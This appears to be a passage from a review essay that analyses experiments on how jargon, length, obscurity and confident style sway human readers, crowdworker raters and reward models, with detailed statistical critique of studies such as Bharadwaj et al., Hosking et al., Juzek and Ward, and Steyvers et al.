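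From 2008 to 2022, Väth and colleagues had 887 biology and biochemistry students in a course on good scientific practice each rate one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience about brain scans lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 but barely changed the circular one's, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students, a far larger sample than any of Oppenheimer's.

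The same researchers then tested 430 people online with all 18 original examples. People with little expertise rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise rose. However, expertise made no clear difference to how well people distinguished good explanations from circular ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, a small gap given that the circular ones explained nothing.

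A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Väth and colleagues cite, found that including neuroscience information had a mild but highly significant effect on people's judgments. The effect was stronger on how satisfied people felt with an explanation than on how convincing they found it or on mock jurors' verdicts.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, found a similar effect with mathematics. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science, where he suspected that some papers included equations to look impressive. He asked 200 American adults who reported having a postgraduate degree to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects job prospects. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times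 to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average, a modest gain given that the individual differences had a standard deviation of 21. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation no higher (−1.3 points). Those with degrees in the humanities or social science rated it 6.6 points higher, and those with other degrees, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. Eriksson also counts medical graduates among those who were not impressed, but there were only 16 of them, and they rated it 3 points higher on average.

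People who had read more than 100 research reports favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Training in mathematics could plausibly explain the difference between fields, but Eriksson did not test it separately from the other differences between engineers and historians.

### Why obscure writers can gain credit

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) offers a theory of why some readers admire writing they cannot understand. People normally treat obscurity as a fault, but when they trust a writer as an authority, they assume the writer has something important to say and may take their failure to understand it as a sign that it is profound. Their admiration then gives other people a reason to trust the writer and to read the next obscure passage just as generously. Sperber argues that a writer's reputation can therefore grow far beyond what the writing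 deserves.

Part of this account has experimental support. PsyPost's *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* describes a study in which 10,195 people in 24 countries read computer-generated nonsense attributed either to a scientist or to a spiritual leader. They found it more credible when it was attributed to the scientist. The study shows that trust in a source can make nonsense more credible, but not that people find nonsense more credible than a clear statement from the same source.

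Oppenheimer's Descartes experiment bears on whether readers take obscurity as a sign of depth in a trusted author, because it varied both the author's reputation and the difficulty of the text. Naming Descartes as the author raised the intelligence rating by about 1.7 points, twice as much as the easier translation did. The harder translation lowered the rating by 0.9 points when readers knew that Descartes was the author and by 0.7 when they did not. If readers took obscurity as a sign of depth in a trusted author, the drop should have been smaller when they knew the author was Descartes.

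This is weak evidence against Sperber, because each group had only about ten readers. His theory is also about readers who don't understand the content, whereas these students could probably work out what the paragraph meant. Oppenheimer suspected that his results depended on readers being able and willing to get through the difficult words.

### Jargon for the public, legalese for lawyers

Hillary Shulman and colleagues at Ohio State University had 650 adults read three paragraphs on different scientific topics, according to We Rep STEM. Half the adults read versions with jargon, and half read versions without. The jargon made readers less interested in science and made them feel that the message was not for them. Jargon may also put people off beyond the passage that contains it, according to Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought*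 (2020).

Defining the terms did not solve the problem, which suggests that unfamiliar meanings are not the only reason people dislike jargon. Shulman argues that specialist words make readers feel they don't belong, even after they learn the meanings. Definitions also add more text to read, which could cancel part of their benefit. Shulman says in Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science* that jargon is appropriate for scientific audiences.

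Lawyers are a good test of whether specialists prefer specialist writing. In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson compared contracts written in legalese with simplified contracts that had the same meaning. Lawyers, like laypeople, understood and remembered less of the contracts in legalese. The lawyers judged the simplified contracts equally enforceable, rated them higher for overall quality and style, and thought clients were more likely to sign them.

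Expertise makes technical terms easier to read, but helps less with convoluted sentences. A lawyer knows what "indemnify" means, but still has to keep track of a long clause in the middle of another clause. The lawyers in the study also considered the plain contracts as enforceable as the ones in legalese, so the legalese had no apparent advantage to make up for the extra effort.

### Replacing words and adding apparent evidence

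*The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* tries to reconcile studies in which jargon makes readers think better of an explanation with studies in which it makes them think worse of it.

One way the experiments differed was in how the text was changed. Oppenheimer's long synonyms and the legalese replaced shorter words without adding information. The equation and the brain scans added information that looked like evidence. Readers who cannot check such evidence have some reason to give it credit, because equations and scans in research papers usually mean something. They have no similar reason to give credit for "satisfactorily" in place of "well".

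In the padded answer about bread, "modality" merely replaces "way", but the sentence about amylopectin appears to report a mechanism. A lay reader could mark the answer down for using "modality" and up for seeming to explain a mechanism.

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) report nine experiments with 6,698 people, which found that jargon could make explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. They concluded that this was because laypeople assumed the jargon filled gaps in otherwise incomplete explanations. People overrated poor explanations with jargon less when they tried to come up with an explanation themselves. This account could explain why the good explanation in Väth and colleagues' classroom study, which had no obvious gap, gained nothing from the brain scans, but not why the circular explanation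 gained so little.

These experiments also show that the result depends on the question. The same explanation can score higher for satisfaction and lower for comprehensibility, so raters asked how good it is could reach the opposite verdict from raters asked how clear it is. Oppenheimer's readers judged the writer, and badly used words are direct evidence about a writer's ability. Eriksson's readers judged research that someone else had summarised, and the equation seemed to be part of the research. Shulman's readers reported their own interest, which can fall even if they believe the text is excellent.

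Expertise can reduce both effects. Neuroscientists read neuroscience terms easily, so they penalize a text less for using them, and can also tell when the terms are irrelevant, which makes them less likely to be impressed. But the expertise has to match the material, since people with long experience of reading research were still swayed by the equation. Oppenheimer suggests that experts might even mark a text down for having too little jargon, because they could take plain wording as a sign that the writer is an outsider. The lawyers, however, did not react this way to plain contracts.

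Seeing two versions side by side could also affect readers' judgments. If the misattribution account is right, readers should penalize needless jargon more in a direct comparison, but Oppenheimer gave each reader only one text, so his results do not test this. Irrelevant neuroscience seems to help an explanation more when readers can compare, since its effect in the meta-analysis was stronger in studies where the same people saw material with and without it. A reader who sees both versions can notice that only one mentions a brain scan.

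## Experiments that make the same model answer longer or more technical

Researchers can test how length or jargon affects ratings by having a language model write two versions of the same answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed in length or in jargon, and asked people which they preferred. People usually chose the shorter or plainer one. Two years earlier, Hosking and colleagues had found that raters gave higher scores to answers that sounded complex.

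### Why both versions are rewrites

Language models asked to lengthen an answer usually also make changes the prompt didn't request, such as correcting typos, tidying the layout or shifting the tone. This is a problem for the simplest method, which would be to have GPT-4o lengthen an ordinary answer and show raters both versions side by side. Raters who preferred the longer version might be responding to its tidier layout.

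Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this with a method from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o writes an ordinary answer, rewrites it to be longer, then rewrites the longer version to be shorter. Raters compare only the two rewrites, so both versions they see have been tidied in the same way.

Suppose that an ordinary answer deserves a score of 5, that tidying adds 1 point, and that extra length takes off half a point:

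| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 5 |
| Longer rewrite | 5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5.5 |
| Shorter rewrite of the longer one | 5 + 1 = 6 |

In this example, greater length lowers the score by half a point, which is the difference between the longer and shorter rewrites. Comparing the longer rewrite with the ordinary answer instead makes length look like an advantage, because the longer rewrite scores half a point higher.

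Reber and colleagues designed the method to find out what affects reward models' scores. In one test, they had a language model reverse the sentiment of answers from a public preference dataset and then reverse it again. A reward model scored the twice-rewritten answers differently from the originals, which shows that the rewriting had changed more than sentiment.

The proof that the method works assumes that unintended changes are equally likely whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature under study, and that they affect the score by the same amount whether or not the text has that feature. Correcting typos probably satisfies both assumptions. A change that GPT-4o makes only when it simplifies a text violates the first, and the second rewrite does not cancel its effect on the score.

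### What the raters chose

To test length and jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, all single English sentences ending in a question mark. For each feature, they recruited 300 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, all of whom had passed the platform's test for AI work. Three people judged each pair of answers. They chose either version or a tie and had to justify the choice in writing, and the majority decided. Raters earned $1 per submission, at a rate of $15 an hour. That allows four minutes per pair, about three times as long as raters typically took in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

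The paper illustrates jargon with two versions of a sentence. The plain version is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The version with jargon begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and later includes "adipocyte lipolysis". Most people deciding whether to exercise would have to look up at least one of those terms.

The majority of raters preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with jargon in 20.9%. These percentages seem to leave out pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, because they match 30 of the 89 length pairs and 19 of the 91 jargon pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues report after removing those. If so, the majority preferred the shorter version in 59 pairs and the plainer version in 72.

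Samples this small give wide 95% intervals, from about 25% to 44% for the longer version and from about 14% to 30% for the version with jargon. Both intervals are below 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain either preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also scored the pairs with four reward models. On average, these scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, a mild preference for length. They showed no preference for jargon, scoring the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, whereas the raters chose it in only 20.9%. On jargon, the reward models disagreed with the raters' majority in more than half of the pairs. Independent choices at those two rates would disagree in about 49%, so the reward models' scores were no help in predicting whether people would prefer the jargon or plain version.

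In a parallel test of layout, raters chose the version with more structure, such as a numbered list, about nine times out of ten, and so did the reward models. The paper prints the wrong prompt for the less structured version (one meant for removing flattery), so it is unclear exactly what people compared. Raters who choose the shorter of two texts may still like headings and lists, which help readers find things without adding much text.

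### How far the raters agreed

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, then averaging. They had already removed ties and three-way splits, so the measure could not fall below 66.7%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 77.3% for jargon, which means that raters were unanimous on only about 14 of the 89 length pairs and 29 of the 91 jargon pairs.

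The raters were unanimous on 16% of the length pairs and 32% of the jargon pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, or slightly less often if they could also choose a tie. On length, the raters leaned towards the shorter version overall but agreed no better than chance about which of the longer answers deserved to win. Some may have valued the detail in a given answer while others found it tedious.

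Majority voting also makes a preference look stronger than it is among individual raters. When the shorter version won by two votes to one, the third rater may have preferred the longer one. If none of these dissenting votes were ties, between 39% and 50% of all individual votes went to the longer version, and between 30% and 44% went to the version with jargon. A single rater would therefore choose the longer answer considerably more often than 33.7% of the time. This matters for RLHF because some projects train on individual judgements and others on combined ones. The evidence that people dislike needless jargon is stronger than the evidence that they dislike extra length.

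### Whether only length or jargon changed

For the length test, GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. The instruction to lengthen can't be followed exactly, because a longer text has to contain something more. In the paper's example, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words. The additions include padding with jargon, such as "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles, and possibly useful advice, such as exercising for at least 30 minutes a day. Raters may therefore have rejected such a version for its jargon or chosen it for its advice, rather than for its length.

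The jargon instructions were less symmetrical. GPT-4o was instructed to use advanced jargon that would "resonate with a technically proficient audience" for one version and simple language "that a non-expert audience can easily understand" for the other. Neither instruction included leaving everything else unchanged. A model writing for beginners may also shorten its sentences, add an everyday example or explain a step that experts already know. It would be less likely to do these things for experts, so rewriting twice does not cancel them. Some of the plain version's lead could come from better explanation instead of simpler words.

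The raters were general crowdworkers, the audience for GPT-4o's plain version but not its technical one, so the specialist terms were jargon in the strict sense. The 20.9% is therefore weak evidence of how a cardiologist would judge "hemodynamic homeostasis", a term that a specialist might read more quickly than a paraphrase.

The order of rewriting may also favour the short and plain versions. GPT-4o always made them by editing the longer or more technical text, and cutting a padded draft is a good way to produce a tight one. Raters therefore compared a padded answer with a trimmed one, not with the answer a user would ordinarily have received. Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature to texts that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from texts that have it, so starting with short answers and adding words might give a different result.

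One-sentence questions probably also favour brevity, because they often have short answers and the raters, who had not asked them, had little use for extra detail. A programmer who pastes in an error message and two pages of code may want far more than the shortest correct reply.

Separate scores for each quality would have helped explain the raters' choices. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of repeated phrases in model output, recommends that raters score readability, relevance and faithfulness to the original content independently, and that researchers add comprehension tests. If raters had found the jargon version harder to read but equally informative, that would have supported the view that ease of reading drives their choice. The written justifications may contain some of this information.

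### Training data that seemed to favour jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues contrast their raters' choices with the data used to train the four reward models. They had GPT-4o label which answers contained jargon in 2,500 pairs from that data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. They conclude that people tended to prefer jargon in the training data, and suggest that raters notice jargon more when it is the main difference between two answers, as in their own experiment.

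However, people made few of the choices in the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled it from public collections and describe who or what decided each preference:

| Collection | Pairs | Basis for the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Helpfulness scores from human raters |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones |
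| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4's judgement |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |

Only HelpSteer2 records which of two answers people found more helpful, and it supplies 8.8% of the 81,973 pairs. Liu and colleagues also list WildGuardMix as human-annotated, but nobody compared its answers for quality. They derived its preferences by rule from labels that marked each request as harmful or harmless and each answer as a refusal or not. The reward models trained on a later edition that leaves out about 5,000 prompts that overlapped with a benchmark, which raises the human share only slightly. If the 2,500 pairs are typical, people compared the answers in fewer than 250 of them.

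The 54.4% therefore mostly reflects the preference of another reward model. ArmoRM may have learned that preference from people earlier, but the figure cannot show this. The subject matter also differs, with mathematics making up half of the Magpie pairs and coding another 14%. GPT-4o labeled only whether an answer contained jargon, not whether a simpler word would have worked. A correct proof will often contain more technical terms than a failed one, and a sensible judge would prefer it because it is correct.

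So the contrast between 54.4% and 20.9% does not show that the same kind of rater likes jargon in ordinary data and dislikes it in an experiment. It may explain why the reward models did not penalize jargon as the raters did, since their training data contained slightly more examples of jargon winning than losing.

### Retraining the reward models

If reward models lack examples in which the answer with jargon is rejected, developers can add them. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the same training data in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They then retrained each reward model to prefer the unchanged answer to the altered one. They made 1,000 of these pairs for length and 750 for jargon, and added 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to the jargon set so that it would not differ too much from natural text.

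The table shows changes in how often the reward models chose the longer or more technical version, and in how often their choice differed from the raters' majority. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
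| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |

After retraining, the reward models chose the jargon version less often, about 22% of the time, which almost exactly matches the raters. Their disagreement with the raters on jargon also fell by more than chance would easily explain. They chose the longer version less often too, but there is no clear evidence that they agreed with people more about length. The intervals treat the results before and after retraining as coming from different pairs, but the pairs were the same, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.

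The retrained models seem to have learned how often people reject jargon, but not which uses of it they accept. The models' disagreement with the majority of raters over jargon started above 50% and fell by 17 points, so it remained at a third or more. Two judges who each picked jargon about a fifth of the time, independently of each other, would also disagree on about a third of the pairs. A rule that always chose the plain version would disagree with the majority on only 20.9%.

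For length, the human verdicts themselves may be part of the problem. When three raters agree no more often than chance would predict, a different panel would probably have reached different verdicts on many of the same pairs, and no reward model could have matched the verdicts closely.

Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results and lowered the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by only about 0.9%. However, GPT-4o wrote the jargon for both the training and the test pairs, using the same instruction. The experiment therefore shows that reward models can learn to give lower scores to jargon that GPT-4o adds when instructed, which may differ from the jargon in a model's ordinary answers.

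### Hidden instructions to sound simple or expert

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of a model's answers by adding instructions to the prompt rather than rewriting existing answers. Raters did not see these instructions. One asked for short words and simple language, as if the model were talking to a child. Another asked for "complex language, long words and technical terms", as if the model were an expert. A third asked for a cautious, uncertain tone, and a fourth for an authoritative, persuasive one.

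Five models of that year, including Meta's Llama 2 and two from the Canadian company Cohere, produced 1,500 answers, some with no added instruction. The tasks were the same as in the earlier experiment: summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Separate groups of raters scored overall quality, checked for errors, and rated how complex and how assertive each answer was. When instructed to write complex answers, the models produced text that raters found more complex and that a standard readability formula scored as harder to read.

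Asking for complexity or for assertiveness raised average perceived quality only slightly, and asking for an uncertain tone lowered it the most. These averages are a better test of what raters like than correlations across the 1,500 answers, because the researchers controlled the instructions. The correlations with quality, 0.53 for complexity and 0.68 for assertiveness, suggest a strong liking for answers that sound expert, but they mix the effect of the instructions with every other difference between the answers. For example, a capable model may use a wider vocabulary and also write a better summary.

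Some of that damage came from refusals. When told to be cautious, the models declined 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without an added instruction. Hosking and colleagues therefore left refusals out when they compared error rates. They also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors the raters had missed. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error.

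| Instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: raters | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| Uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 | 10.5 |

Complex wording did not make answers seem noticeably more accurate. Raters reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the small difference was not significant. An assertive tone did make answers seem more accurate. Raters found errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found them in nearly a quarter. If "gelatinised amylopectin recrystallises" persuades anyone that the padded answer about bread is correct, the confident tone may be more responsible than the vocabulary.

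The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, so the expert instruction may have improved the content. The evidence is thin, though, because the reported percentages fit 15 answers out of 60 and 11 out of 59, and a difference of four answers could easily be chance.

The figures for repetition bear more directly on verbosity. The researchers marked 15.2% of the complex answers as repetitive, while the raters marked only 3.2%. Both groups found little repetition in the simple answers. Raters may overlook a repeated point when it is restated in different long words. For example, someone who had not understood the sentence about amylopectin would take "refrigerated bread stales more rapidly" as a new point. However, the researchers' figure again rests on only about nine answers, and raters with a minute or two per pair could have missed the repetition by skimming.

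The same data suggest that the training method may affect how assertive a model sounds. At a given level of quality, raters found answers from Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, more assertive than those from Cohere's larger model, which had learned from preference scores in a different way. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the two models also differed in size, data and much else.

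### Words that models overuse

A smaller change in wording leaves an answer's length and subject nearly constant. Language models are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "underscore". These are not technical terms, but many are needlessly formal, and "underscores" can often be replaced with "shows". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters might be the cause of this overuse.

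To find words that language models overuse, Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One had only its initial training, and the other had also learned from preferences and instructions. The second version used "underscore" as a verb about 29 times as often as the first, and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. It then wrote hundreds of 100-word abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward dropped abstracts containing the most notorious words, including "delve", and picked 30 pairs in which one abstract had many of the remaining overused words and the other had few. The abstracts with many averaged 105 words, and those with few averaged 104.

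Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, where English is widely used and companies often hire raters. Each person judged 20 pairs. Two further items contained a mid-text instruction to click the left button, and 158 people were excluded for failing this check, which suggests that paid raters may not read dense text closely. After further exclusions, 4,039 judgements remained, and 52.4% favoured the abstract with more overused words.

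Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats the 4,039 judgements as independent, even though each person judged up to 20 pairs and about 135 people judged each pair. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and report a z of 33.2. However, that z compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%, the rate expected if raters had no preference. Compared with 50%, the same regression gives a z of about 1.5, which is not significant, so the experiment does not establish the preference, though it may be real.

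The two abstracts in each pair also differed in more than vocabulary, because Llama used the keywords to write each one separately. One may have described a result more clearly or sounded more like a medical paper. When the richer abstract contained "nuanced", raters chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, which would mean that raters tolerate a stock word until they recognise it as one.

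Juzek and Ward argue that training can entrench even very slight preferences for certain words. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% chance of being preferred corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines "rather than" and related contrasts, which critics regard as a mark of machine prose, and finds a similar pattern. In recorded comparisons, people favoured answers that contained "rather than", and did so more consistently than machine judges. The effect for each pair was modest, and the analysis adjusted only for length, so the answers may have differed in other ways that raters liked. A more controlled test compared the same sentence with and without its "rather than" clause, but used four reward models instead of human raters. All four preferred the sentence with the clause.

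### Why complexity gained in one study and jargon lost in the other

The conflict between Hosking and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. The instruction to write in complex language raised quality only slightly, so the difference left to explain is between a slight gain in one experiment and a clear loss in the other.

The two studies defined simple writing differently. Hosking and colleagues told models to write as if to a child, and few adults want a news summary or product description in that style. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for language that a non-expert could understand, which is how most adults would like a question answered. Raters could prefer ordinary adult prose to both childish prose and jargon, in which case ratings would rise with complexity up to a point and then fall.

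Length may work the same way. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, scores rose with length only up to a point, and some of the answers were probably too short. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened an answer that GPT-4o had written to be as helpful as possible. If that answer already covered the question, the extra words would mostly lower its score.

The effect of rewriting an answer can depend on the original, as a recent experiment on tone shows. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), people rated replies to someone who had asked for a verdict on their own behaviour, along with rewrites that sounded more open to that person's view. When the person was in the wrong, the preference for the rewrite was about four times as strong for replies by humans as for replies by a model, even after accounting for length. The model replies probably already sounded receptive, so rewriting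 them made less difference. By the same reasoning, extra detail should help a terse answer more than a thorough one.

The content of the answers also varied more in the earlier study. A model that answers from scratch as an expert may choose different facts from one that addresses a child, and raters would be right to reward better facts. Rewriting an answer keeps most of its content, so it comes closer to testing the wording alone. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues is therefore better evidence on the narrower question of needless jargon, despite its lopsided instructions.

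Raters' judgments may also depend on what they saw next to each answer. Hosking and colleagues paired answers from different models, while Bharadwaj and colleagues showed the same answer in two wordings, gave people more time and asked for reasons. The two results fit the misattribution account's prediction about side-by-side comparisons, but they support it only weakly because the studies also differed in their models, tasks and instructions.

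## Experiments with wrong answers: whether length and polish hide errors

In the rewriting experiments, both versions of an answer made much the same claims, so people's choices showed which version they preferred but little about what they believed. To test whether extra words or smooth prose make false claims more believable, experimenters have to show people wrong answers. Hosking and colleagues had already found that raters reported fewer errors when an answer sounded assertive, which gave some reason to suspect that style can hide errors.

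### Factual errors, short answers and bad grammar

For *Style over Substance* (2025), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions. Some answers were correct, some contained deliberate factual errors, minor or major, and some read as if a learner of English had written them. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Crowdworkers, experts and two language models then compared the answers in pairs.

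Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use for rankings. The ratings average 1,000, and a version that leads another by D points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is the Bradley–Terry curve on a different scale. The table gives the ratings of five of the twelve versions.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
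| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Intermediate learner's English, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answers with several major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which means they would choose the false answer about 58% of the time. Experts would choose it about 31% of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from crowdworkers by 121 points, while several major errors lowered it by only 66. Experts marked answers down more for the errors (270 points) than for the shorter length (133 points).

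The most likely reason is that crowdworkers missed many of the errors. The ratings imply that when both answers were about 100 words long and one contained several major errors, crowdworkers chose the correct answer only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts. This doesn't show that crowdworkers like padding, because cutting an answer from 100 words to 50 can remove things a reader wanted, and a rater may be right to mark it down for that. It is harder to defend penalizing missing detail nearly twice as much as major errors.

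Wu and Aji also conclude that factual errors lowered ratings less than bad grammar did, but their judges differed on this. GPT-4 and Claude rated the answers in learner's English below even those with several major factual errors. Crowdworkers rated the two about equally. Experts rated the answers in learner's English 216 points higher, and seem to have given more weight to content than to grammar.

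As a remedy, Wu and Aji proposed having judges compare accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, with an Elo rating for each. This made GPT-4 a noticeably better judge, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' ratings. This may be because GPT-4 identified errors but let good prose outweigh them, whereas the crowdworkers missed the errors. Separate ratings help with the first problem, but a judge who missed an error still has to rate accuracy without knowing about it. GPT-4 had also written the errors, which may have made them easier for it to identify.

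### Explanation length and confidence

A rater may prefer a false answer overall without believing it, so Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked about belief directly. They showed 301 people in the United States a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which came from academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

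Most participants had no way to check the answers, and for the trivia they had instructions not to look anything up. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues measured two things about people's confidence, one of which was calibration, or how well it matches how often the answers are correct. If people give twenty answers a 90% chance of being correct and only twelve are, their confidence is 30 points too high. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across bands of confidence, weighted by the number of judgements in each band. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, it was about 29 points, and almost the same for people who thought they knew the subject well.

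The other is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same answers, so they contained information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

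To test length, Steyvers and colleagues showed other participants explanations of three lengths. The models wrote the long ones without a word limit, and the median length was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short ones, the models had to use as few words as possible, and the median was 24 to 34 words. The shortest included no reasoning, only how sure the model was of its answer.

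People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The evidence that length mattered was strong, since the data were 25 times as probable if it did as if it did not (a Bayes factor of 25). But the extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as probable if there was no true difference as if there was one. Longer explanations therefore made both right and wrong answers more believable.

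The design probably made it harder than usual for people to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Every explanation in this part of the study began with a phrase stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and the researchers spread these phrases evenly over the questions, regardless of the model's actual confidence. People therefore could not learn from "I am sure" whether an answer was correct, yet the phrase strongly affected their confidence. This effect could easily have hidden a small benefit from the explanations.

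The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people look. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would start out too trusting. The choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations raised confidence further, because the same questions appeared with explanations of all three lengths.

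*Personalized to Persuade*, a more recent experiment (2026) on warm and personalised chatbots, found that neither the length nor the readability of the answers each participant received predicted how much their confidence changed. However, the experiment did not vary length separately, and length changed with the personalisation it was designed to test. Within each version of the chatbot, the correlations were at most 0.18, which leaves room for a small effect. This is a reason to doubt that length always raises confidence, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes length directly.

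Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied another kind of extra text, the reasoning trace, in which a model works through the problem before answering. Many chatbots now display this trace or a summary of it. The researchers gave 559 people a chatbot and ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions, chosen so that the chatbot would be right only half the time.

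The fairest comparison is between people who saw only GPT-5's answers and people who also saw summaries of its reasoning. The summaries raised average trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, but people solved 6.11 problems on average with the summaries and 6.18 without them. Both groups thought they had solved about eight. The summaries also didn't help people tell which of their solutions were right. On a 100-point scale, confidence was 6.5 points higher for right solutions than for wrong ones without the summaries, and 6.2 points higher with them.

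People who saw a full trace did worse, with 5.46 problems solved. The trace's length could have lowered their scores, but so could using a different model or having to press a button to see its final answer.

### The cost of checking

A longer answer leaves a rater less time to check its claims. Suppose a rater has 80 seconds for an answer, reads four words a second, and needs 30 seconds to check one claim. One claim in the answer is false, and the rater doesn't know which.

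| Answer | Time left after reading | Claims checked | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words, two claims | 70 seconds | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 160 words, the same two claims with padding | 40 seconds | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| 160 words, eight claims | 40 seconds | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 240 words, the same two claims with padding | 20 seconds | none | 0% |

The numbers are invented, and a sensible rater would skim the padding, but they show two ways length can make an error harder to find. Padding takes time to read, and detail adds claims to check. At the same length, the error is harder to find in the detailed answer than in the padded one, though it is also a smaller part of the answer's content. Jargon slows each check because the rater has to work out what the claim means before looking it up.

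Raters still have to judge the claims that nobody checked, and the easiest thing to go on is how the answer looks. Steyvers and colleagues think their participants did this. They cite 1984 work by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who found that the number of arguments swayed people with little personal stake in an issue, while people with a stake paid more attention to the arguments' quality. Paid raters usually have little stake in whether the answer is true. Length and ease of reading stop being useful cues once a model can produce them just as easily for a wrong answer.

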